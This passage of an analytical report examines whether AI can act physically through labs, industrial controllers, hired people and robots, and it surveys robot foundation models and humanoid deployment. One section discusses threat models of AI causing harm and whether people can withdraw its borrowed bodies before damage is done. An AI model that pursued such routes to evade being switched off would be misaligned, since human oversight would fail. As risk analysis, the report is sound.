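A better language model would not necessarily solve this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 survey of AI agents, notes that automated laboratories existed before language models and depend on much besides them. A laboratory can be well connected but able to make only a few kinds of movement, or dexterous but hard to connect to an agent. A language model adds planning and knowledge, but people still have to solve these engineering problems.

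So if premise 2 means that AI can have no physical effect, it is false of laboratories. AI can choose and run real experiments for days with nobody touching the equipment. It cannot restock the shelves, clear every jam or make a new instrument, and the experiments don't supply it with power or chips. Still, multipliercg suggests that a system able to operate biological laboratories by itself might already pose a catastrophic risk, even though it would be far from self-sufficient. The Boston laboratory did not have that much autonomy, since people stocked it and decided what kinds of experiment it would accept.

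### Industrial controls

A programmable logic controller is a small, rugged computer that runs machinery. Many times a second, it reads sensors such as the level gauge in a water tank, runs its program, and sets outputs that start a motor, open a valve or trip a circuit breaker. Factories, waterworks and power stations depend on these controllers. A controller, together with its sensors and machinery, meets the minimal definition of a body.

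Engineers often connect industrial controllers to a network so that staff can watch and adjust a plant from a control room or another city. The controller usually cannot check whether a person or a program sent a command, or why. A command to open a valve will work if it is valid and comes through an account or connection with the necessary access. Network access to a controller therefore gives a person or program a way to act on the physical world.

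In December 2015, human intruders used industrial controls to open circuit breakers at Ukrainian substations over a network, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within hours by operating the equipment by hand.

AI is now helping people break into the organisations that run such equipment. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning dated 5 December, states that attackers have run AI-enabled campaigns around the world since at least October. They have targeted several critical infrastructure sectors, which the FBI says include government and law enforcement. The tools automate much of an intrusion, from studying the target to taking its data. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that the FBI writes "super intelligence" because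 an executive order requires it to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

Skinner also reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The victims include federal agencies, state and local governments, and organisations that run critical infrastructure.

In these warnings, the FBI describes break-ins and stolen data, but no cases of an attacker moving pumps or breakers. A water company's billing office also counts as critical infrastructure, so an attack on critical infrastructure can involve copying files without affecting the water supply. People still pick the targets and supervise the tools, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026).

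People have used network access to move machinery, and AI tools can do much of the work of gaining such access. It is reasonable to infer that AI could help someone do physical damage in this way, and that a sufficiently capable AI could do it alone. But the campaigns that the FBI describes are evidence only that AI tools can help gain access. Nobody has yet publicly shown that access gained this way was used to move machinery in those campaigns.

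Unlike drones and laboratories, industrial controllers also run the power stations and cooling systems that AI depends on. An AI that commanded them might keep its own electricity on for a while, but it would not be self-sufficient, because it could not deliver fuel or replace a worn bearing.

### People for hire

People are the most versatile bodies available to AI. A person can climb stairs, clear a jammed rack and notice when a liquid foams. Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people directly through a website called RentAHuman. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, people list their skills and hourly rates, agents hire them for jobs such as making a delivery, taking photographs or attending an event, and the workers receive cryptocurrency when they finish.

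Few of the early jobs seem to have gone well. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that 30 people applied for a $40 job collecting a parcel from a post office, but it remained undone. RentAHuman claimed to have more than 70,000 registered people, but researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. A reporter looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, Ars Technica, 2026).

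It is also unclear how often an AI is really the employer. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found that 99 of 303 job offers on the site, about a third, came through channels that let software post jobs automatically. Some of those 99 may be jobs that a person thought of and told a program to post. Artificial Studio (2026), a company blog, recounts an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, whose reporter tried the site and interviewed its users. The blog concludes that the popular picture of AI agents managing human labour on a large scale was false.

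The company behind RentAHuman reports more recent progress in its profile on the website of Y Combinator, an investor. It says its live projects include data collection for robotics companies and a laundromat managed by AI, and that they help it learn how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures. This is a start-up's description of its own experiments, so it is better evidence of what the company is trying than of what it has achieved.

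Thirty people wanted the parcel job, so it must have failed for some reason other than a lack of willing workers, perhaps in choosing an applicant, giving instructions or making payment. At Ginkgo, by contrast, GPT-5 proposed more than 20 extra ingredients, and the staff obtained those that were on sale and gave them to the robots. They did this physical work because they had a budget, a shared project and a reason to take the AI's suggestion seriously. This fits Katja Grace's argument that power comes largely from having a place in society. An AI inside a trusted organisation may get far more physical work out of people than one that advertises to strangers.

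An AI can also get help without paying people. multipliercg notes that some people have come to believe that an AI is sentient, grown attached to it and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes. They acted even though they may have misread the AI, which may not have wanted anything.

AI can affect the world through hired people, though the open market for their work has produced little so far. Of these bodies, only hired people can do every kind of maintenance AI needs, because people already do it. But an AI that relies on them for its upkeep still depends on humans.

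### Borrowed bodies and the power to switch them off

A defender of premise 2 can reply that AI uses all these bodies only with people's permission, which they can withdraw when they see something they do not like. Ginkgo can disconnect GPT-5, a drone crew can leave its drones in their boxes, a plant's staff can close a valve by hand, and a hired worker can stop answering messages.

An AI using these machines could not carry on for long if people stopped supplying and repairing it. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI could already do without people. It is a weaker reply to the claim that AI could do harm, because people would have to notice that something was wrong and withdraw their permission in time.

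The FBI warns that AI-enabled attacks on computer networks move significantly faster than attacks by people. It advises organisations to set up their systems to cut off stolen accounts and isolate affected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. A drone with terminal guidance leaves much less time for people to intervene. If it can finish its attack without a radio link, its pilot cannot call it off while the link is down.

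Knowing that something is wrong can be even harder. The fixed program that Bauer and colleagues wrote would stop an agent from damaging the refrigerator, but it checks voltages and temperatures rather than the purpose of an experiment, so a harmful experiment could stay within every limit. Similarly, someone who collects a parcel for an online client may not know what is in it or what it is for.

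Switching off one copy of a program may also achieve little once other people have copied it. The FBI's warning centres on ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing a network's defences that attackers have misused. ThreatRoundup reports that the tool disappeared from the software-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A search of internet records from June to late November found 8,427 exposed control panels for it, and 7,596 first appeared after its removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

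People can most reliably switch off a machine that stops unless they keep helping it. The A-Lab halts when a rack jams or an ingredient runs out, and it stays halted unless someone gets it going again, so people can end its work by doing nothing. But to stop a drone in flight or an intruder controlling a power grid, somebody has to notice the danger and act before the damage is done.

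## Robot foundation models: how they work and how well they generalise

Most machines that AI can already command, such as liquid handlers and valves, make only a few kinds of movement, while a person can do almost any physical job with the same pair of hands. Developers train robot foundation models on data from many robots and tasks to try to give machines some of that range. How soon premise 3 of the practical embodiment objection fails depends partly on whether these models learn general physical skills or only the tasks they were trained on.

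### From camera image to movement

The most common kind of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers typically build one by taking a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and training it further to output movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works from December 2022 to October 2026.

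Suppose a person tells a robot arm to put the red bowl on the green coaster. One camera points down at the table and another is mounted on the arm's wrist. The model receives the latest image from each camera, the written instruction, and the current positions of the robot's joints and gripper. The vision-language part processes these inputs together. Its web training data included many examples of bowls and coasters, so nobody has to program a bowl detector.

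An action component then outputs a chunk, which is a short sequence of future movements. Each movement is a list of numbers, often seven for a single arm: three for how far the hand moves, three for how it turns and one for the gripper. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts again. If the bowl has slipped, the new pictures show it and the next chunk can correct for it.

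A VLA is a policy π(A | o). It gives the probability of each possible action chunk A, given an observation o that consists of the images, the instruction and the joint positions.

Chunks help because many VLAs are so large that they can compute only a few times a second, while smooth movement takes dozens of commands a second. Chunks also limit compounding error, in which a small mistake puts the arm somewhere it never was in training, making the next prediction worse. A robot that waited for each new chunk would keep pausing, so newer systems compute the next chunk while the current one runs. They treat the movements that will happen during that computation as fixed and plan the rest to join up with them.

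Most VLAs use only the current observation. Kadam and Parsa explain that long histories take a lot of computation to process, and that a policy trained on them can learn to rely on cues unrelated to the right action. But a single image of a pepper pot does not show how many times the robot has already shaken it.

### Tokens, noise and predicted video

The first VLAs treated movement as text. The designer divides the range of each number that describes a movement, such as how far the hand moves forward, into intervals and gives each interval its own token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. The model then produces a movement token by token. This requires no change to the language model, but the intervals are coarse and a chunk of 70 numbers takes 70 predictions in a row, so the method works poorly for fast, delicate tasks. A later method, FAST, compresses the chunk before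 turning it into tokens, which removes much of this disadvantage.

The main alternative starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into a movement. In diffusion, a network learns to remove noise from demonstrated movements, and then applies the same skill to pure noise. Flow matching, a close relative, is now the usual choice in the strongest systems. During training, the developer mixes a demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε:

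x = (1 − τ)ε + τA

Here τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all movement). The network receives the mixture x, the value of τ and the robot's observation, and learns to output A − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. When the robot is working, it has no demonstrated chunk, so it draws fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps until it reaches a usable chunk.

Starting from different noise each time lets a model produce different movements in the same situation. If half of the demonstrators reached round a cup on the left and half on the right, the model can go either way, whereas one that predicted the average movement would hit the cup.

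A VLA learns which movements to make, but its training usually teaches it little about how those movements will change the scene. World-action models, a newer family, predict upcoming video frames and movements together. Most start from a video-generation model, which has learned how scenes change over time but is weaker at following and reasoning about language. Developers can also train them on ordinary video of people, which shows what happens next even though it contains no motor commands.

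DreamZero, a world-action model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), learned from about 500 hours of varied robot data. Its developers report that, on tasks and in places it had not seen, it made more than twice the average progress of leading VLAs. After each chunk, it replaces its predicted frames with real ones so that errors do not pile up. Generating video takes a lot of computation, and even after a 38-fold speed-up the system could run only about seven times a second.

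### From RT-2 to Gemini Robotics 2.5

Google's RT-2, released in July 2023, was the first vision-language-action model (VLA). It was trained on robot recordings and on questions and answers about web images, and could apply some of what it had learned from the web to robot control. It had 55 billion parameters, ran on a cloud service and made one to three predictions a second.

OpenVLA, a free, open model, followed in June 2024. It learned from 970,000 recorded episodes in a collection that 21 institutions had contributed to. With 7 billion parameters, it outperformed a relative of RT-2 that had 55 billion. RT-2 and OpenVLA both represented robot actions as tokens. In October 2024 the company Physical Intelligence combined a vision-language model with flow matching in π0, which it trained on about 10,000 hours of recordings from seven robot set-ups. π0 could send a robot up to 50 commands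 a second.

Its successor π0.5, released in April 2025, cleaned homes that were not in its training data. That data included recordings from about 100 homes, recordings from other robots and material from the web. The model did considerably worse in new homes when the developers removed the data from other robots and places. The web data helped mainly with unfamiliar objects and had no statistically significant effect on overall success. It may therefore help a robot recognise objects more than it helps the robot handle them.

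By late 2026 several systems could do more than π0.5. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded laundry with a type of robot on which it had no laundry training. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls a whole humanoid, including its legs. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes a demonstration in which a robot was given one instruction, to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, then walked to a table and picked up the can. Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new robot body in a few hours.

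Gemini Robotics 2's success rate varied widely between tasks, according to Google DeepMind figures reported in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. A humanoid using the model succeeded in 76 percent of attempts to pick things up from a shelf, 68 percent from a table and 46 percent from the floor. With five-fingered hands, it succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in.

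*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next version on 10 November as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) ("DeepMind releases Gemini Robotics 2.5"), success rates were 30 to 100 percent higher than the earlier baseline's, depending on the kind of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30 percent faster. On individual tasks, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) ("Google unveils its strongest robot VLA") reports that success rates rose from 0 to 93 percent for closing a toolbox and from 0 to 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

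The most publicised result came from working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96 percent of the time. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the whole job, while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. Google DeepMind (2025) had introduced this division of labour with an earlier version, in which the planning model writes an instruction for each step and the VLA carries it out.

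The robot did useful work in a real factory without a person steering it, which is a considerable advance on tidying a laboratory table. But it had a few weeks of additional training first. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that this training had markedly improved performance and that little of the gain was lost on the real line, according to 科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026) ("Google launches its strongest robot model"). The 96 percent figure therefore measures skill at a task the robot had trained for. Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the test lasted or whether the robot kept pace with the line.

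### Why robot data is scarce

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but nobody had been recording the joint angles and motor commands of robots doing housework. Developers therefore have to create most of that data, usually by having people control robots remotely to demonstrate each task. The 10,000 hours of data used to train π0 equal roughly five years of full-time work for one person.

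The recordings are also hard to reuse, because motor commands that close one robot's gripper may not work on a robot with different joints. In *WLA³*, Liu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out that there is plenty of video of people using their hands, but little of it includes accurate measurements of how the hands moved, and software that estimates hand positions from video makes errors. They try to get round this by training a model to describe how a scene changes between two moments, in a form that can apply to a human hand or any robot. They then use robot recordings to train the system to learn which motor commands produce such a change.

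Other developers use different substitutes. NVIDIA trained its humanoid model GR00T N1.7 partly on 20,000 hours of first-person human video. Qwen-VLA's training included 7.2 million simulated examples. Robots can also learn from their own attempts, including failures, if the training data records how well each attempt went.

Epoch AI found that large models for robotic manipulation use only about 1 percent of the computing power used to train frontier AI models. This suggests that robot models have stayed small more for lack of data than for lack of chips. If developers solved the data problem, they could make their models much larger with existing computers.

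More training data seems to help. Liu and colleagues increased the data for their model from 5,000 to 20,000 hours, and its average success on six real-robot tasks rose from 57.6 to 81.9 percent. π0.5 scored 66.2 percent on the same tasks. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the results do not show how far the trend would continue.

### Near-perfect scores in simulation

LIBERO, the most widely reported test for VLAs, consists of tasks for a simulated arm on a table. Scores are now close to the maximum. *NF-VLA* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that completed 1,967 of 2,000 attempts (98.35 percent). The model started from an ordinary vision-language model and learned about movement only from LIBERO's own demonstrations. A model can therefore get a nearly perfect score without any broad training on robots, so a high score is weak evidence of general physical skill.

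Success rates fall when the simulated scene changes slightly. In tests by Deng and colleagues, the same model scored 72.6 percent on LIBERO-Plus, which contains 10,030 altered versions of the tasks with different cameras, lighting, backgrounds, wording and object positions. Kadam and Parsa report that two older models, OpenVLA and π0, scored above 90 percent on the original test but 0 percent on another variant, LIBERO-PRO, after its designers moved the objects slightly. In LIBERO-Plus, a new camera angle or a new starting position for the arm cut the success rates of several models from about 95 percent to under 30 percent. Many of these models largely ignored the instruction, which suggests that they had learned where the arm usually goes in each scene.

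*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) examined this failure more closely, also in simulation. Five objects lay on a table: an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker. The arm had to grasp the one named in the instruction. In the easiest version, each object stayed within its own region of 4 by 6 centimetres. In the hardest, each could be anywhere in an area of 35 by 50 centimetres. The researchers trained the models separately for each version and recorded whether the arm grasped the right object, whether it grasped anything, and whether the hand ended up near the right object.

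SmolVLA, a small open model, grasped the right object 90 percent of the time in the easiest version of the test and 2 percent in the hardest. Increasing the demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 did not help. π0.5 reached 6 percent in the hardest version. For another test, SmolVLA was trained on every object and every region, but not every pairing of the two. It succeeded in 44 percent of attempts with familiar pairings and in none with new ones.

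Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the models can still grasp but fail to connect the instruction to the right object. The results for new pairings support this, because the arm still grasped something in 31 percent of those attempts. The conclusion is less convincing for the hardest version, where SmolVLA grasped something in only 12 percent of attempts. Even with a single object on the table, it succeeded in only 15 percent, so the model seems to have had trouble locating objects as well as choosing between them. The researchers also trained only the action component of π0.5 and kept its vision-language part fixed, so full training might have produced a better result.

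The variety of the data may explain why this study appears to conflict with that of Liu and colleagues, who found large gains from four times as much data. This study's 100,000 demonstrations all showed the same five objects on the same table, while Liu and colleagues used human video, simulation and several kinds of robot. Experiments with RT-1, a predecessor of RT-2, had already provided evidence that variety matters more than volume. If that holds generally, a company cannot produce a general-purpose robot just by recording more of the same few jobs.

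### Tests on real tables

Real-robot tests are slow, and their results are hard to compare because laboratories usually run them on their own equipment. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that any laboratory can build for about $1,050. It uses a cheap robot arm, two cameras and a photographer's light box that keeps the lighting constant. Before each attempt, a person positions the objects to match a reference picture.

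The test has ten tasks, such as putting bread on a plate, folding a towel, opening a toy oven and pressing a button a given number of times. Huang and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations of each task and used them to train seven policies. Four were VLAs already trained on other data, and three were smaller models trained from scratch. Each policy then attempted each of 90 scenes once. Fifty scenes resembled the demonstrations, and 40 introduced new colours, shapes or numbers of repetitions. Including a second set-up and preliminary runs, the researchers ran more than 800 attempts of up to 90 seconds each.

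| Policy | Earlier training on other data | Success in familiar scenes | Success in changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Yes | 54% | 35% |
| π0 | Yes | 34% | 30% |
| SmolVLA | Yes | 26% | 30% |
| X-VLA | Yes | 14% | 7.5% |
| ACT | No | 18% | 7.5% |
| Diffusion transformer | No | 16% | 5% |
| Flow-matching transformer | No | 12% | 2.5% |

Earlier training clearly helped, although X-VLA benefited little. New colours hurt performance less than one might expect. π0.5 folded a towel of an unfamiliar colour in four attempts out of five and put bread on a plate in all five, but it never stacked blocks in new colour combinations. It did worse on the three tasks that required counting, succeeding in 5 of 15 attempts with familiar scenes and 2 of 15 with changed ones. When asked to shake the pepper twice, the policies kept shaking and never put the pot down, as one would expect from models whose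 input covers only the present moment.

These percentages don't measure each model's general ability. Each task had only five attempts per condition, so one lucky grasp changes a task's score by 20 points. The arm is also cheap, and hard blocks slip if the gripper closes at a slightly wrong angle. The ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers. When someone new to the test built a second copy of the setup elsewhere, π0.5 succeeded in 68 percent of attempts at five of the familiar tasks, compared with 72 percent on the original.

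In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested which changes to the setup most reduce a robot model's performance. They trained π0 to do three tasks with an industrial arm: pick up a blue block, set a cup upright, and take the lid off a pot and put a green block inside. They then varied the height of the table, the position of the main camera and the position of the object on a grid of 121 points. They ran all 2,331 combinations that the arm could reach and scored each attempt by how far the robot got through the task.

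The demonstrations had covered only two opposite quarters of the table, two of the three heights and two of the three camera positions. Performance fell most when the object was in a quarter without demonstrations, slightly less when the camera was in a new position, and least when the table was at the new height. But the table moved by only an inch, while the new quarters were about 6 inches from the old ones and the new camera position was about 2.5 feet away, so a larger change in height might have reduced performance more.

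The losses in performance roughly added up, so changing both the camera position and the table height lowered performance by about the sum of the two separate losses. This is better than if the changes had made each other's effects worse, because a robot in an ordinary house meets many small changes at once. But several moderate losses can still add up to make a robot fail.

### Long jobs

A robot that usually succeeds at a single action may still fail at a long job. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the whole job, the job succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent per step, a 100-step job succeeds about 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, about 90 percent of the time. At the 96 percent that Apollo 2 achieved in the Mercedes-Benz plants, it would succeed less than 2 percent of the time. When sorting brackets, a robot can misplace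 one and still place the next correctly, but somebody has to find and correct the mistake.

When a robot can recover from mistakes, its chance of finishing a task depends on how often it makes errors it cannot fix. If it makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps and cannot fix any of them, it has a 37 percent chance of finishing 100 steps. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand ends in failure, and the chance rises to 90 percent without any improvement in its first attempts. Fixing half of the mistakes would raise it to about 61 percent.

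A robot has to notice a mistake before it can recover from it. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a planning model that watches live video, instead of occasional still pictures, to catch failures such as spills as they happen. The robot also has to know what to do next, which is hard to learn from demonstrations in which everything goes right. Physical Intelligence therefore trained a later model on demonstrations, the model's own attempts and corrections by experts. The model learned to favour actions that turned out better than expected. This training more than doubled the amount of work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate on the model's hardest tasks, which included folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes.

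The simple calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Liao and colleagues saw their policy behave consistently when they repeated a trial in the same configuration. A robot that fails to grasp a block because the block is in an unfamiliar spot may therefore fail again in the same way, unless it moves the block or approaches it differently. Some mistakes also can't be fixed by trying again, such as dropping a glass or putting a chemical in the wrong container.

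### General skill and trained skill

There is real evidence that robot foundation models have some general physical skill. π0.5 cleaned homes that were not in its training data, π0.7 transferred laundry folding to a different robot, and DreamZero made progress on new tasks. A robot that only replayed memorised movements could not have done these things. However, the developers chose the tasks and ran the tests.

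VLA-REPLICA and the studies by Liao and by Emukpere show that the skills of such models can be narrow. The models often cope with a new colour or a similar object, but a move of a few inches, a different camera position or an unfamiliar pairing of object and place can make them fail. All three studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest systems of late 2026 would probably do better. How much better is uncertain, because Google DeepMind chose the tasks on which it reports large gains, and those results do not show how well its models perform after the camera is moved.

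A robot can replace a person at a particular job without having general skill, if developers can train it for that job with little enough data and time. In some cases the requirements are already modest. Huang and colleagues used 50 demonstrations per task, Apptronik needed a few weeks to prepare for the Mercedes-Benz lines, and DreamZero adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of data. A factory that sorts the same brackets all year can justify a few weeks of training. A burst pipe in a flooded basement is harder, because the repair cannot wait for weeks of training and the next burst pipe will be in a different place.

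Training a robot for a new task also still depends largely on people, who demonstrate the task and correct the robot's mistakes. Emukpere and colleagues instead had software agents generate all 100,000 demonstrations through trial and error. But the simulator they used gave the agents the exact position of every object, which a robot in a real room has to work out from camera images.

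## Humanoid robots: hands, reliability, deployment and money

A robot foundation model can do only what its robot's hands, motors and battery allow. Legs and jointed hands are hard to build, but many companies put these models into humanoids because people built their surroundings to suit the human body. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* gives this as an important reason for the interest in humanoids. Stairs, door handles and hand tools suit a robot of human size and reach, so a humanoid could in principle take over a job without anyone rebuilding the workplace.

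The case for humanoids is also economic, because a single design made in huge numbers should be cheaper per machine. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes Figure's chief executive, who sees a choice between building millions of kinds of robot that each do one task and building one humanoid that can do millions. Figure also expects its robots to learn from ordinary video of people, because a humanoid sees and moves much as a person does.

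The Stanford review replies that other kinds of robot often handle materials or do repetitive assembly better, and that copying the full range of human movement adds cost without guaranteeing better work. According to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026), the research firm Gartner expects wheeled, purpose-built machines to outperform humanoids in busy warehouses for now. Brooks agrees, though he has a commercial interest because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots. He thinks that in fifteen years people will use "humanoid" for machines with wheels, one to three arms and, often, simple grippers.

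A warehouse owner can choose whichever machine moves boxes most cheaply. But the physical bottleneck covers everything people do to keep the world running, including rare repairs in old buildings that nobody would redesign for a robot. Specialised machines could take over much of the routine work and still leave people with jobs like those repairs. Humanoids are a more ambitious attempt to replace people in those jobs too.

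### Touch and fingers

Most robot hands are still suction cups or a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industry.

Human hands also sense far more than robot hands do. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two videos from a laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long, even though she can still see the matches and feel the forces in her muscles.

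Brooks's argument about humanoids runs roughly as follows.

1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways to capture and prepare the right data. Speech recognition, for instance, uses signal processing that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs.
2. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch.
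4. Figure and Tesla plan to train their humanoids on video of people, which contains no touch data.

Therefore, these humanoids will not learn to use their hands as people do, however much video they get.

He also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing, because their policies turn current sensor readings directly into a movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

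The third step concerns people, but a machine might manage with different information. A reader made this point in a comment under the essay, suggesting infrared, ultrasound and several other kinds of sensors. Brooks replied that he did not object to any of those and was arguing only that ordinary cameras are not enough. This concession narrows his conclusion to a criticism of a training method, which a company could change by adding sensors and collecting new data. He still thinks the research will take years and that some of the sensors must be in the robot's skin.

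Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and that her dexterity is very different from other people's. Without touch, nobody can reach into a bag, recognise several objects unseen and pull out the right one. He says many factory workers do that kind of thing all the time.

The success of language models is a more serious problem for Brooks, as it was for his older claim that meaning requires a body. He admits that it astonished him. A third reader suggested that enough video might likewise make up for missing touch, but pointed out that no internet-sized store of data on dexterous movement exists.

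Brooks's whole argument could also be right and still not matter much, because many jobs do not need human dexterity. Simple grippers have done exact, repetitive work in factories for decades. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson estimates that robots trained from demonstrations work to within 1 to 3 centimetres, which is enough for folding towels. Robots can be far more precise in a fixed workplace. China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that robots from the Shanghai company AgiBot loaded and unloaded parts on a tablet production line to within 1 millimetre. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment site's review of the industry, reports that sewing robots from another company, Aitu, separate pieces of fabric with 97 percent success.

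These results suggest that humanoids do not need human hands to be useful, but they do not refute Brooks's claim about doing *every* manual job. The robots' skill is still uneven. One humanoid unscrewed light bulbs far more reliably than it screwed them in. Touch may be part of what it lacked, since a person screwing in a bulb feels the thread catch.

### Batteries, falls and wear

Battery life limits how long a humanoid can work between charges. Agility Robotics, an Oregon company whose humanoid Digit carries plastic containers called totes, announced a battery in March 2025 that lasts up to four hours. GeekWire reports that Digit can work up to 20 hours a day. At four hours per charge, 20 hours of work takes five charges and leaves only four hours a day for charging, so a site that runs 24 hours a day needs spare robots. This adds expense more than it prevents deployment, at least where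 electricity is reliable.

Falls are harder to deal with. People walk on springy legs and store energy in their tendons from one step to the next. Brooks explains that humanoids are stiff and stay balanced by using powerful motors to pump in energy whenever they start to tip. If the robot falls anyway, that energy makes its metal legs swing fast. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass and needs about eight times the energy, so the safety of a half-sized robot is little evidence that a full-sized one is safe. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-sized humanoid while it walks.

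Better control has not removed this danger. Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter* (2026) reports that humanoids beat human records over 100, 400 and 1,500 metres at a competition in August 2026. But a robot that falls while running fast can hit someone harder than one that falls while walking slowly. For now, manufacturers can put the robot in a workcell, an area physically separated from people. Agility is designing the next Digit to work beside people without barriers and plans to make it generally available at the end of 2027.

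Safety rules slow companies that want to sell robots for shops, hospitals and homes. These rules would matter less to an AI that did not care whom its robots injured, or to one running a factory with no people in it. But a robot that falls over still stops working, and may break something it needs.

Nobody yet knows how long humanoids will last. Agility assumes a working life of five years in its financial projections (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). At 20 hours a day, that would be 36,500 hours per robot. The company's Digit robots had worked about 65,000 hours in total by September 2026, less than two such lifetimes. A customer who buys a Digit outright pays about $200,000, then about $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, so five years of these fees cost nearly as much as the robot. People do this maintenance, which is part of the physical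 bottleneck.

### Announced, shipped, working and unassisted

Reported numbers of humanoid robots can count those a company has announced, shipped, put to work, or left to do a job without human help. Each of these numbers is usually much smaller than the one before, and headlines often use the number announced.

The robot numbers in an announcement can refer to a factory's capacity or a conditional order. Tesla has installed most of a production line in Fremont, California, that could make a million Optimus humanoids a year, but *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) describes only "early production", with customer deliveries planned for 2027. The warehouse operator GXO may take up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years, depending on trials that begin in 2027 (*GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, Robotics & Automation News,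 2026).

Sellers reports an estimate by the research firm IDC that manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than the 18,500 it counted for all of 2025. Chinese companies made about 95 percent of them. The largest sellers are AgiBot and Unitree. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that Unitree, which is based in Hangzhou, sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025. It also sold 33,294 four-legged robots.

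Far fewer humanoids do real-world work. IDC estimates that about 70 percent of the shipments in early 2026 went to research laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. The other 30 percent, roughly 7,500 robots, went into real-world work, up from about 16 percent, or some 3,000 robots, in 2025. The 2025 figure roughly matches an estimate from Alex Zhou, founder of the company LinkerBot, who put the number actually working in the low thousands. An analyst at the bank HSBC gives a more favourable estimate, attributing about half of Chinese demand to factories. IDC and the analyst may classify robots differently, and a robot can also stand in a factory without doing useful work.

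Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in a speech in August 2026 that the company's robots were working in a car factory and doing simple tests in its own plant. He said Unitree had not attempted a large rollout because the robots were less efficient than human workers and needed new training for each task. 证券时报 reported the speech in *大跌超16%，王兴兴，最新发声* (2026) ("Down more than 16%: Wang Xingxing speaks").

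| Company | Announced | Built or shipped | Known jobs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 40,000 to 50,000 shipments in 2026 | 15,000 built by June 2026 | Eight robots on a tablet line for six days | China Daily |
| Unitree | No large factory rollout yet | More than 5,500 shipped in 2025 | A car factory and tests in its own plant | China Daily, 证券时报 |
| Tesla | A line for 1 million a year | Early production, none to customers | None for customers | Owens |
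| Figure | – | – | A BMW plant for 11 months, now over | Sellers |
| Agility | 1,000 ordered by one customer | About 10 of the newest model | Nine customer sites, with three robots at GXO | Nexithon Technologies, Crowe |
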